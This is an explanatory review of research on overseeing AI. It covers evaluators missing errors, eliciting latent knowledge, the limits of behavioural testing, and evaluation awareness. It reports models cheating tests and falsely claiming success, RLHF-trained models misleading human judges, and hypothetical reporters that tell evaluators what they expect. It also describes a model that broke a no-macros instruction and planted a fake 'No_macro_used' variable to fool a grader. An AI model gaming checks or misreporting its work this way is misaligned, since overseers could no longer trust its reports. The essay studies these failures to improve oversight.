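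Current models sometimes present failure as success. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' documents reporting that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. But the testers could count these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are easy to catch at present, so the figures are stronger evidence that agents will make misleading errors than that reviewers will miss them.

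One reply to the whole argument is that science corrects itself. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, but abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues raise this example and answer that correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology. In safety research, an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error, with possibly catastrophic results.

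This answer is convincing for the decision to deploy a system that could do catastrophic harm, but less so for the research that comes before, since researchers can safely learn from a wrong theory about today's models. The dispute therefore depends on whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, and people may be systematically wrong about that too.

### An experiment on persuasion, and its critics

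Researchers can test whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human approval, makes wrong work more persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers.

In the reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters answered questions about passages that averaged 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, it chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 people hired online, who had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, another model of the same size wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. They could write and run their own tests.

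The team trained the reading model against a reward model built for the task and, separately, against one built from general preferences. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Setting | Rise in human approval (points) | Human verdicts that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after training |
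|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct after training in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares error rates on the same questions. Carelessness does not explain the programming result, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Some faulty programs passed every test a student wrote, and the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read. But there were only ten students, and the rise in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

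Later work cast serious doubt on the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, according to a check with GPT-4o. The reward model did not see the passage. A model trained under these conditions can learn to sound correct without being able to learn to answer correctly. When they reran the training, the model ended up answering with the same letter about 98% of the time.

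They then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages, and let the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original study it had stayed near 50%. They say the missing text entirely explains why the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly in the original study. But in their control run, which removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall. The missing text explains why the model failed to learn the task, but the choice of model or the added reasoning must explain part of the difference too.

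Wen and colleagues replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that popular training software commonly cuts inputs short, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time cannot check long documents either. That is a reasonable defence of withholding it from the reward model, which stood in for an evaluator without access to the facts. But it does not justify hiding most of the passage from the model that had to answer, because a more capable system that people cannot check may well know the right answer.

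The programming result is more credible. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which could have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. The critics would nevertheless be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect, and they accept that optimising for human feedback gives systems an incentive to mislead. They did not repeat the programming training or either study with people. The experiment gives some evidence that training can make wrong programs more persuasive, but its figures for the reading task are a poor guide to what ordinary training does.

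Despite its faults, the paper passed peer review at a leading conference, and other researchers cited it as a natural example of misleading behaviour. A team that wanted to build on the code discovered the faults after noticing strange answers, and its critique appeared at the same conference a year later. One reader of the forum post then asked an AI model, Fable 5, to look for bugs in the original code. The model found the truncated inputs, along with some possible faults that the reader had not checked.

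### Whether AI judges can replace people

That anecdote suggests that AI judges can detect things human reviewers miss, although the reader already knew what to look for. AI judges are also cheap enough to run on every output. They can replace people only if their errors are rare, or at least differ from the errors of the systems they judge.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. Raw agreement is misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently will still be right or wrong together on 82% of questions. The basic measure corrects for this:

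similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel's team used a version that also accounts for each model's confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

The team had nine AI judges grade 39 models on questions from a set of 8,707, without showing the judges the right answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For example, the largest Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). When the team controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and a judge's scores was still between 0.35 and 0.65. A developer cannot remove this bias just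 by keeping a model from judging its own answers.

More worryingly, among 130 models, those with higher accuracy made mistakes more like those of comparable models from other developers. Kohli's test of nine judges had already shown that current judges often err together, and this trend suggests that better judges may not be more independent. The evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, and it does not establish what causes the similarity. Part of the trend could come from mistakes in the answer keys, since accurate models would tend to give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong. Still, developers who want to catch a system's errors with a different model have reason to measure how similar the two models' mistakes are before trusting the judge.

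### How many human labels a judge can save

A more modest plan uses some human labels to correct the AI judge. The judge grades every answer, experts grade a small random sample, and the developer uses the differences to remove the judge's bias from the estimated accuracy. Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

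The limit comes from how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth. If ρ is the correlation between them and the judge can grade an unlimited number of answers, the standard correction reduces the number of labels needed to

labels needed with the judge = (1 − ρ²) × labels needed without it

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and estimating this precisely enough would take 1,000 expert labels without a judge.

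| Judge | Expert labels needed |
|---|---|
| No judge | 1,000 |
| 90% of verdicts right, errors split evenly between good and bad answers | about 800 |
| 90% of verdicts right, errors only on good answers | about 560 |
| 99% of verdicts right, errors split evenly | about 110 |

A judge much better than the model saves most of the labour, but one that is only as good saves at most 44% in this example. That maximum rises towards half as the accuracy of both judge and model approaches 100%. The theorem's condition, that the judge is no better than the model, is likely to hold at the frontier, where a new model may be better than every available judge. Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings in practice than the theorem allows.

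The theorem is about estimates of a model's average accuracy, so a judge may still be useful for finding individual errors. The theorem also assumes that the expert labels are correct. On tasks that are hard to supervise, those labels contain systematic errors, and correcting the judge towards them builds the same errors into the result.

Another approach uses the judge's known error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's rates of accepting good and bad answers into the estimate, where most existing methods either take the verdicts as true or rely on rough corrections. In the simplest version, if a judge approves a share A of all answers, accepts a share t of the correct ones and a share w of the wrong ones, then

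share of answers that are correct = (A − w) / (t − w)

Suppose a judge approves half of all answers and accepts 80% of the correct ones. If it accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 40% of the answers are correct. If it accepts 48% of the wrong ones, about 6% are correct. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the rate at which people accepted wrong programs also rose by about 18 percentage points during training. A developer who measures a judge's error rates before training and relies on them afterwards could therefore greatly overestimate how many answers are correct.

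### When disagreement between models reveals an error

Developers may have no trusted labels at all. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tested whether a second model can help without them. The second model reads the first model's answer and assigns a probability to each token. Either low probabilities for the answer's tokens or general uncertainty about what should come next can serve as a warning that the answer may be wrong.

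Each warning's score is the probability that it is stronger for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one. A useless warning scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The table gives averages over pairs of models. Of the two cross-model warnings, it shows only the better one for each task.

| Task | First model's own uncertainty | Warning from a second model |
|---|---|---|
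| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Trivia questions with a source text | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Trivia questions without a source text | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| School mathematics | 0.58 | 0.62 |

A second model helped most on the multiple-choice questions, where a model of a different family but similar size worked as well as a much stronger one. On trivia with a source text, stronger second models did better, presumably because they had learned facts that the first model had not. In mathematics, these warnings were weak, and having the second model solve the problem itself and comparing the answers worked far better. That method scored 0.90 on pairs of models whose accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points, but it takes more computation.

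The warnings fail when both models make the same mistake. For one pair with nearly equal accuracy on trivia, the low-probability warning scored 0.42, which is worse than chance. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the second model in each pair was always at least as accurate as the first. Gorbett and Jana therefore did not test a judge weaker than the system it checks, which is the situation developers face at the frontier.

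Disagreement between models is still an easy way to decide which answers experts should examine first, and AI critics or debates can help the experts examine them. To find errors that the models share, the experts also need to check a random sample of the answers on which the models agree. If 2% of those answers are wrong, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. The experts then have to recognise the error, which people often fail to do on hard-to-supervise tasks.

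## Reporting the truth or reporting what the evaluator would believe

When experts overlook an error, the system that made it may still hold the information needed to find it. For example, a model that writes a flawed proof might detect internally that one step fails, even though the proof gives no sign of it. If developers could get the system to report that information, they would depend much less on their own ability to check its work. The obvious approach is to train the system on questions that people can answer and hope that it answers the other questions honestly too.

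In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained why this hope may fail. Their title has become the name for the problem of training a capable AI system to report what it knows, including facts that people cannot observe.

### The guarded vault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. People can watch the room through a camera, but they do not know how to operate the building's many locks, motors and other devices, so an AI system operates them. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would like best.

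Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let him take the diamond and place a screen in front of the camera showing the diamond still there. People would approve both videos, and a wide enough search may well find a sequence that fools the camera. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than their AI system finds ways around them.

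They propose asking the system instead. To predict the false picture, the predictor must have worked out that a screen would cover the lens, so in a plain sense it knows about the tampering. Developers could add a second component, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" To train the reporter, developers could let a weak AI system run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. People would label what happened, and training would reward the reporter for matching their labels.

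### Two reporters with the same score

This training could produce two different reporters. A direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether that point is on the pedestal. A human simulator uses only the video and the list of actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude.

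| What happens | What a person concludes | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it behind a clumsy screen | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect screen | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

The training data cover the first three rows, where both reporters get full marks. Developers leave out cases like the last row because people would label them wrongly, but these are the cases they wanted a reporter for. If such a case were included by mistake with the label "safe", the direct translator would lose a mark for reporting the truth.

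The same ambiguity affects any evaluator that learns from human verdicts. An AI judge trained to grade proofs may report whether a proof is sound or whether a referee would accept it, and these reports differ only when the referee would be wrong.

One reason to expect the honest version is that the predictor has already inferred what is happening, so translating its conclusions may be the most natural way to answer. But people produced the labels, so a model of how people judge videos would in one sense explain the labels more accurately. Christiano and colleagues do not claim to know which version ordinary training would produce.

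### Looking for a strategy without a counterexample

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a counterexample, a situation in which the strategy could produce a dishonest reporter. The builder then either shows that the situation is implausible or proposes a better strategy. A counterexample counts only if the system understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer and has the information to know that the answer is wrong.

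For most of these rounds they assume that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by arrows that show which depends on which. Real AI systems are messier, but the authors see no reason why a sound strategy should fail on a predictor this simple. They look for strategies that survive the worst case because methods that work on human-level systems might stop working soon after systems pass that level, with little time to replace them. A counterexample therefore shows that a strategy could fail, but doesn't show how likely failure is.

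#### Better-informed evaluators

One way to separate the two reporters is to create cases in which the person who labels the data knows more than a person watching the video. Suppose a trusted operator runs the vault and tries to fool an observer. The camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. The operator labels the case "tampering", so a reporter that simulates the observer is marked wrong and the direct translator is not.

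The breaker replies with a better simulator, a reporter that could work out what an ideally thorough person would conclude after checking all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would match the operator's labels whenever the predictor had recognised the trick, but it would still miss an attack based on some fact about transistors that no human understands.

The builder can then use AI assistants to extend human understanding, so that people can label those cases too. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and work well. In their counterexample, training may acquire knowledge with less computation than any process that people can follow. For instance, a future model that predicts how proteins fold may take far less computation to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. The researchers want a solution that needs only slightly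 more computation than training the system without it. Within that limit, the predictor may still know things that the best-informed human does not, and a reporter that simulates the best-informed human would get every training question right.

Better evaluators are still useful despite these counterexamples. Each improvement exposes some simulators and shrinks the range of cases in which the remaining ones give wrong answers. But even well-informed people cannot judge the cases that remain, so nobody could tell from the reporter's answers whether it was honest about them.

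#### Penalties on complexity and computation

If no available data separate the two reporters, developers can try to make training prefer one of them for other reasons. In place of the error alone, training would minimise

error on the questions + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Both reporters make no errors on the training questions, so the one with the lower penalty wins.

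A penalty on complexity seems to favour the direct translator, which needs only a dictionary from the predictor's terms to human ones, while the human simulator has to contain a model of how people understand the world. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor while the human model stays the same size. If the human model takes a million lines of code, and the dictionary takes 100,000 for a small predictor and two million for a very large one, the penalty selects the honest reporter with the small predictor and the dishonest one with the large. Developers who tested the penalty on small predictors would see it work. Christiano and colleagues admit that their example of a growing dictionary, for a predictor that reasons in ever finer physical detail, isn't very realistic, but they think that translating from existing neural networks may already be complex.

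A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The human simulator has to reason through the human model afresh for every question, while the direct translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. The penalty fails if the training questions are too easy, because simulating a person then takes a fixed, modest amount of computation, and looking up an answer in a predictor with ten trillion variables may take more. Making the questions very hard does not necessarily help, since neither reporter could answer some of them, such as what an encrypted message says. Developers would need questions that are hard to answer by human reasoning but that the predictor has already answered. The authors could not rule out that such a set could be constructed, and they considered this one of the more hopeful directions.

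They also tried penalising reporters that read from late stages of the predictor's computation, because a human simulator would need the final video, while a direct translator would need only the earlier steps that establish where the diamond is. The breaker's counterexample is a careful thief who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. After the tampering, people will believe the diamond is safe whether or not he takes it, so a reporter under pressure to answer early can save computation by saying "safe" before the theft is decided.

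The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that a contest in early 2022 drew 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total. Thirty-two proposals won prizes because they got past every counterexample already listed, but the organisers found new counterexamples to them too.

One prize-winning idea was to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly. Suppose a thief puts up his screen faster in each of a series of thefts, taking 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter. By the tenth theft, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. A direct translator answers "stolen" throughout, while a human simulator suddenly switches to "safe". The penalty requires a measure of how similar two situations are, and the natural choice is the similarity of the predictor's internal states. But a predictor might store its conclusions as sentences, and adding the word "not" to a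 sentence would barely change the internal state even though the situation it describes is very different. An honest reporter would then also have to change its answer abruptly, and would be penalised for it.

### A theorem about perfect feedback

Many rounds of this game had not ruled out a training signal that reliably produces an honest reporter. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a broad class of strategies cannot guarantee an honest reporter.

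They describe training with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which. Some nodes represent facts about the world, one represents the system's decision and one represents its reward. An arrow into the decision means the system can see that variable when it decides.

Their main example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. These measurements are observable variables. Sunshine is a latent variable, because it affects the measurements but nobody measures it directly. Since the developers cannot see whether the sun was shining, they cannot make the reward depend on it directly, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to reward.

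A variable can be latent for one party and observable for another. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and the planet remained latent for all of them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. In the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, the relevant variables are latent for the people asking the questions, whether or not the AI system can observe them.

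#### Capability, truthfulness and honesty

Friedl and colleagues call a system robustly capable under a set of conditions if it earns the highest possible expected reward under each of them. Suppose a weather reporter, whose reward depends on the actual wind, learns that its wind gauge is stuck on "no wind". If it is robustly capable, it stops repeating the reading and infers the wind from its other measurements.

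An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it is the system's own best guess. Formally, an answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if, for every other possible value y′,

P(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the system observes)

where P is the probability according to the system's own model of the world. A system that gives sunshine a probability of 60%, rain 20% and fog 20% is honest if it answers "sunshine", even if it was raining.

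A football referee who relies on linesmen can be honest and wrong for two reasons. He may lack information, as when the linesmen are right 99% of the time but wrong on this occasion. Or he may have a faulty model of the world, as when the linesmen are always right but he overrules them because he wrongly believes they have been bribed. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a system with enough information and a good enough model always guesses correctly, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.

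This result seems to favour the simple plan. Developers cannot reward honesty directly, because they cannot see what a system believes, but they can reward true answers wherever they know the truth. A system can best earn this reward by giving its honest best guess.

#### The statement and the proof

The impossibility theorem shows why the plan still carries no guarantee. It assumes that

- training covers some conditions but not all possible ones;
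- the system earns a reward when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess, and nothing otherwise;
- the evaluator makes no mistakes under the training conditions, but makes some under other conditions;
- the training strategy is indifferent between systems that are robustly capable under the training conditions, which means that, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

The strategy may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. An evaluation simulator generalizes the idea of a human simulator. It reports what the evaluator would conclude, whether the evaluator is a person, an AI judge or some other procedure.

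The proof compares two goals that a system might acquire:

honest goal: 1 if the answer is the most probable value of Y given what the system observes, otherwise 0

simulator's goal: 1 if the answer equals the evaluator's verdict, otherwise 0

Under the training conditions, the evaluator is always right, so the same answers are best for both the honest goal and the simulator's goal. A system that pursues the simulator's goal under all conditions therefore earns the highest possible reward in training and counts as robustly capable there. Under some other condition, the evaluator is wrong and the system gives the evaluator's wrong answer, which earns 1 by the simulator's goal and 0 by the honest goal. Since the strategy may produce any robustly capable system, it may produce this one.

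Suppose the developers train the weather reporter on data from stations where they have installed sunshine recorders, so their feedback is always right. At other stations they would have to guess from the temperature, and would call any hot day sunny. On a hot, overcast day at one of those stations, the system might infer from the rainfall and wind that the sky was cloudy. An honest system would report this, but an evaluation simulator would answer "sunny", even though it had given the right answer at every station in its training data.

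#### Why perfect feedback does not help

Feedback changes a system only by rewarding some answers more than others, and correct feedback rewards the two goals equally throughout training. Suppose someone believes beforehand that training is four times as likely to produce an honest system as an evaluation simulator. If the trained system then answers 10,000 training questions perfectly, or a million more of the same kind, the odds are still four to one, because either kind of system would have done so.

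Economists have long known how to give people an incentive to reveal private information. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues point out that this works because the auctioneer actually hands over the object. Developers want an AI system to also answer honestly after training, when nobody can check its answers and it receives no reward. Training therefore has to shape what the system aims for, but rewards alone do not determine which aim it acquires.

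Imperfect feedback can make matters worse. According to a companion theorem, if an evaluator's mistakes during training are learnable, meaning that the system can predict them, then every robustly capable system is dishonest. Random slips like those of the proof reviewers in the earlier example do not have this effect, because the most likely verdict is still the true one. But if the reviewers share a blind spot, a system that recognises a subtle flaw they all miss is rewarded only if it does not report the flaw.

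This companion result applies only to systems that maximise the reward exactly, so it may be less alarming in practice than it sounds. If evaluators make predictable mistakes on one training question in 1,000, an honest system still earns 99.9% of the highest possible reward, and real training may stop well short of the maximum. The pressure towards dishonesty grows as evaluators get a larger share of questions predictably wrong, and as training captures more of the remaining reward.

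### What the theorem leaves open

The impossibility theorem relies heavily on the assumption of indifference, which is that a training strategy may produce any system that does well in training. Under that assumption, a single dishonest system that does well in training is enough to prove the theorem. The proof provides such a system and shows that correct feedback cannot rule it out. But the theorem does not give the probability that training will produce that system, and it would hold whether an honest result was almost certain or very unlikely.

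Indifference also depends partly on what developers know. Ordinary training might have a strong inductive bias towards honesty, meaning that it tends to settle on honest systems among those that fit the data equally well. If developers had good evidence of such a bias, the strategy would no longer be indifferent and the theorem would not apply. If the bias existed but nobody had evidence of it, the systems would be honest but developers would have no assurance that they were. The penalties that Christiano and colleagues examined are attempts to build in such a bias, so the theorem does not rule them out. Some preferences don't help, though. For example, a strategy that discards all systems below some level of ability isn't fully indifferent, but honest systems and evaluation simulators can both reach that level.

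The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine more than a system's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but for future work they suggest giving feedback based on a system's internals, testing elicitation methods on models with known hidden knowledge, and studying how honesty generalises from easy questions to hard ones. Examining internals has already shown some promise. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, probes usually recovered the right answer from models trained to answer falsely whenever the name "Bob" appeared.

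The builder would still face difficulties with access to internals. Several contestants proposed detecting a human simulator by its resemblance to a model that predicts human behaviour. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could scramble the same simulation so that nobody could recognise it or adapt it to other uses. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating the predictor's knowledge, even a scrambled simulator may be simpler than translation, in which case a penalty on complexity would not remove it.

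In other respects, the theorem's setting is easier for developers than reality is likely to be, because it assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables. A question about sunshine then has a definite counterpart in the system's model. Christiano and colleagues regard a mismatch between the two sets of variables as a central part of the problem, though they were unsure whether it made up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty. A system that understood the weather in entirely different terms might have no belief about sunshine to report until somebody had worked out a translation. Without the assumption, an honest reporter would therefore be harder to define as well as harder to obtain.

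Christiano and colleagues had already concluded in 2021 that using information beyond a reporter's behaviour seemed necessary, because many reporters would do well in training and some of them would behave badly afterwards. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. That estimate allowed for strategies that penalise a reporter for how it computes its answers, so Friedl and colleagues' theorem gives little reason to lower it. But the theorem means that a developer who relies on correct answers alone needs another argument that the system will stay honest where nobody can check.

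## What good behaviour in tests can show

Developers usually supply that further argument from a track record. If a system has behaved well in thousands of tests, they reason, it will probably behave well in use. Simple arithmetic limits how far this goes. If a system fails in a share p of cases, the probability that n independent tests show no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails each test independently with probability p, the probability that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 0.1%, which still allows 10,000 failures in ten million uses.

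| True failure rate | Chance of no failure in 3,000 tests | Expected failures in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 99.7% | 10 |

A system that passes all 3,000 tests may have a true failure rate of zero, but a system that fails once in 100,000 uses would almost certainly pass them all too. The tests therefore give little assurance if a single failure could do great harm. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to one in ten million would take about 30 million tests without a failure.

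The 0.1% bound depends on assumptions that real tests often don't meet. If the 3,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios in 30 wordings each, and the system treats all wordings of a scenario alike, they count as only 100 tests and the bound is 3%. If the evaluator detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 0.2%. If 1% of actual uses are of a kind the tests never covered, the system might fail in all of them, which raises the bound to about 1.1%, or 110,000 failures in ten million uses. A developer who keeps adjusting a system until it passes the same 3,000 tests cannot use the formula and needs fresh tests.

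### Making tests resemble use

Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from real conversations. They remove identifying details, cut each conversation off at some point and let a new model continue it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, compared this method with a set of prompts chosen to be challenging. In 13 categories, the rate in real use changed by a factor of more than 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while the challenging prompts predicted it in 7, about as many as guessing would.

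Many safety tests, unlike real use, describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such answers are a poor guide to how a model behaves as an agent, when it is connected to software that lets it act. They imagine telling a model that it will be replaced tomorrow and could secretly copy itself, then asking whether it would. A real agent in that position would receive a stream of chat messages about lunch, a fire safety policy and an email announcing that the company will switch to a new version of a model the next day. It would have to work out that it was about to be replaced and that it could copy itself. It could also take many small steps and react to the result of each one, whereas the questionnaire allows only a yes or a no.

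Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and that answers might still predict actions. Until someone shows that they do, 3,000 good answers can bound the rate of bad answers but not the rate of bad actions.

### What finite testing cannot settle

Realism matters most when a system's behaviour depends on signs of testing. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved that no finite set of behavioural tests can establish that such a system is aligned. The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees only behaviour, in a limited range of situations, and that systems can respond to cues connected with the test. It also assumes that training might have produced either of two systems that behave identically in every situation the test can create and differently elsewhere.

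If two systems respond in the same way to everything that can happen in a test, including every cue, then both are equally likely to produce any given test record. They are therefore equally likely to receive any verdict based on that record, so a pass does not change the odds that the tested system is one rather than the other.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent that has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. The test consists of 1,000 layouts, all with visible guardrails marking the safe path, but only half of the layouts in use have guardrails. An agent that avoids lava and an agent that merely follows guardrails both pass all 1,000 tests, which seems to show that each fails at most 0.3% of the time. But the second agent may fail in half of the layouts it meets in use. A third agent takes a dangerous shortcut to save steps whenever guardrails are scarce. It also passes,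 so the test cannot distinguish an agent that merely relies on a cue from one that pursues a different goal.

The theorem assumes that the two indistinguishable systems exist, which makes it less surprising than it may sound. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result, and it gives no probability that training will produce the bad system. A tester who thought of removing the guardrails would expose both faulty agents at once, while no number of further tests with guardrails would expose them.

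Santos-Grueiro also derived a limit on how far behaviour can differ between tests and use. For any kind of behaviour,

difference in probability between test and use ≤ √(2I)

where I measures, in nats, how much the system's observations reveal about whether it is in a test, when both are equally likely beforehand. If they reveal nothing, I is zero and the system must behave the same in both. Suppose its only clue is a yes-or-no signal that is right 55% of the time. Then I is about 0.005, and the two probabilities can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

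That margin is still wide compared with a failure rate of 0.1%. To guarantee that the rate in use stays below 0.2%, a developer would have to make the tests so realistic that such a signal was right no more than about 50.05% of the time. The formula describes the worst case, and a system may well ignore the clues it has. But realism alone cannot give a developer a guarantee against rare failures.

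### When the system changes after the test

Developers often keep training a system after testing it, and customers adapt systems to their own tasks. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that even unlimited questioning cannot establish how a system will behave after such an update. They call a system aligned if it gives none of a list of forbidden answers to particular questions, and robustly aligned if it still gives none after one training step, of any size, on a given set of data. The data can be harmless and unrelated to the forbidden questions.

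The proof uses the fact that different weights can produce identical answers. For example, suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. With a = 2 and b = 2, it multiplies every input by 4. With a = 0.5 and b = 8, it does the same, so the two versions answer every question identically. Suppose each version then trains for one step on a single example with input 1 and correct output 5. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, the first version ends up multiplying its inputs by 4.84 and the second by about 10.5.

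Bakman and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a network can match an aligned one on every possible question and still give a forbidden answer after a further training step. The number of forbidden answers that can appear this way has no upper limit and can grow in proportion to the number of hidden parameters. They also produced language models that passed standard tests of privacy, safety and honesty, then failed after one harmless update.

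The team deliberately made these models fail, so they are evidence that such systems can exist, but little evidence of how often ordinary training produces them. Earlier research that the team reviews found that ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. A developer who has the weights can deal with part of the problem by applying a planned update to a copy and testing the result. The theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only questions put to the system before the update. But the developer cannot test every update that a customer might make later, and test results for one version of a system may not hold for the next.

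### Recognising a test and deceiving the tester

Evaluation awareness is a system's recognition that somebody is testing it. It is spoken if the system mentions the test in its answer or written reasoning, and unspoken if only the system's internals show it. Santos-Grueiro uses the term more broadly, to mean any dependence on information connected with the test. That definition would include the agent that follows guardrails with no notion of a test.

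A system can recognise a test and still answer honestly, just as a driver may drive as usual during a driving test. In joint work with the testing firm Apollo Research, OpenAI defined covert actions as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. A system can take such actions without considering whether it is being tested.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company offered only to selected partners, describes two relevant cases. In one test, a simulated credit union customer asked to add a beneficiary to some accounts and hinted at suicidal intentions. The model gently mentioned crisis lines. Its internals suggested that it took the exchange for a safety test, but its response was appropriate whether or not the customer was real. In the other case, during training, the model had instructions not to use macros but used them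 anyway. It then defined a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True", which had no function in the program. The internal readings suggested an attempt to fool an automatic grader, although the model's written reasoning never mentioned one.

To measure how often a model is aware that it is being tested, Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's internal activations into short plain-language descriptions. Researchers applied it to conversations from automated audits, in which one AI model puts another through difficult situations. They first removed the conversations that openly mentioned testing. Of the turns in the remaining conversations, 83.0% showed no sign of awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed awareness. In most of that 7.6%, the model did not voice its awareness, so a developer reading only its words would have missed it.

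For comparison, the researchers examined about 2,700 turns of real programming work inside the company. They found unspoken awareness in seven turns, or roughly 0.3%, and spoken awareness in none. Nobody was testing the model there, so 0.3% is a rough estimate of the tool's false alarm rate. Anthropic warns that the rate could be higher in dramatic situations like those in the audits.

The rate also depends on whether turns or conversations are counted, and 28.7% of conversations contained some unspoken awareness. Results from a second method, which compared activations on prompts that did and did not mention a test, agreed only weakly with those from the first. The figures therefore show that unspoken awareness occurs and that the audits provoke it much more than ordinary work does, but they are too uncertain to serve as precise rates.

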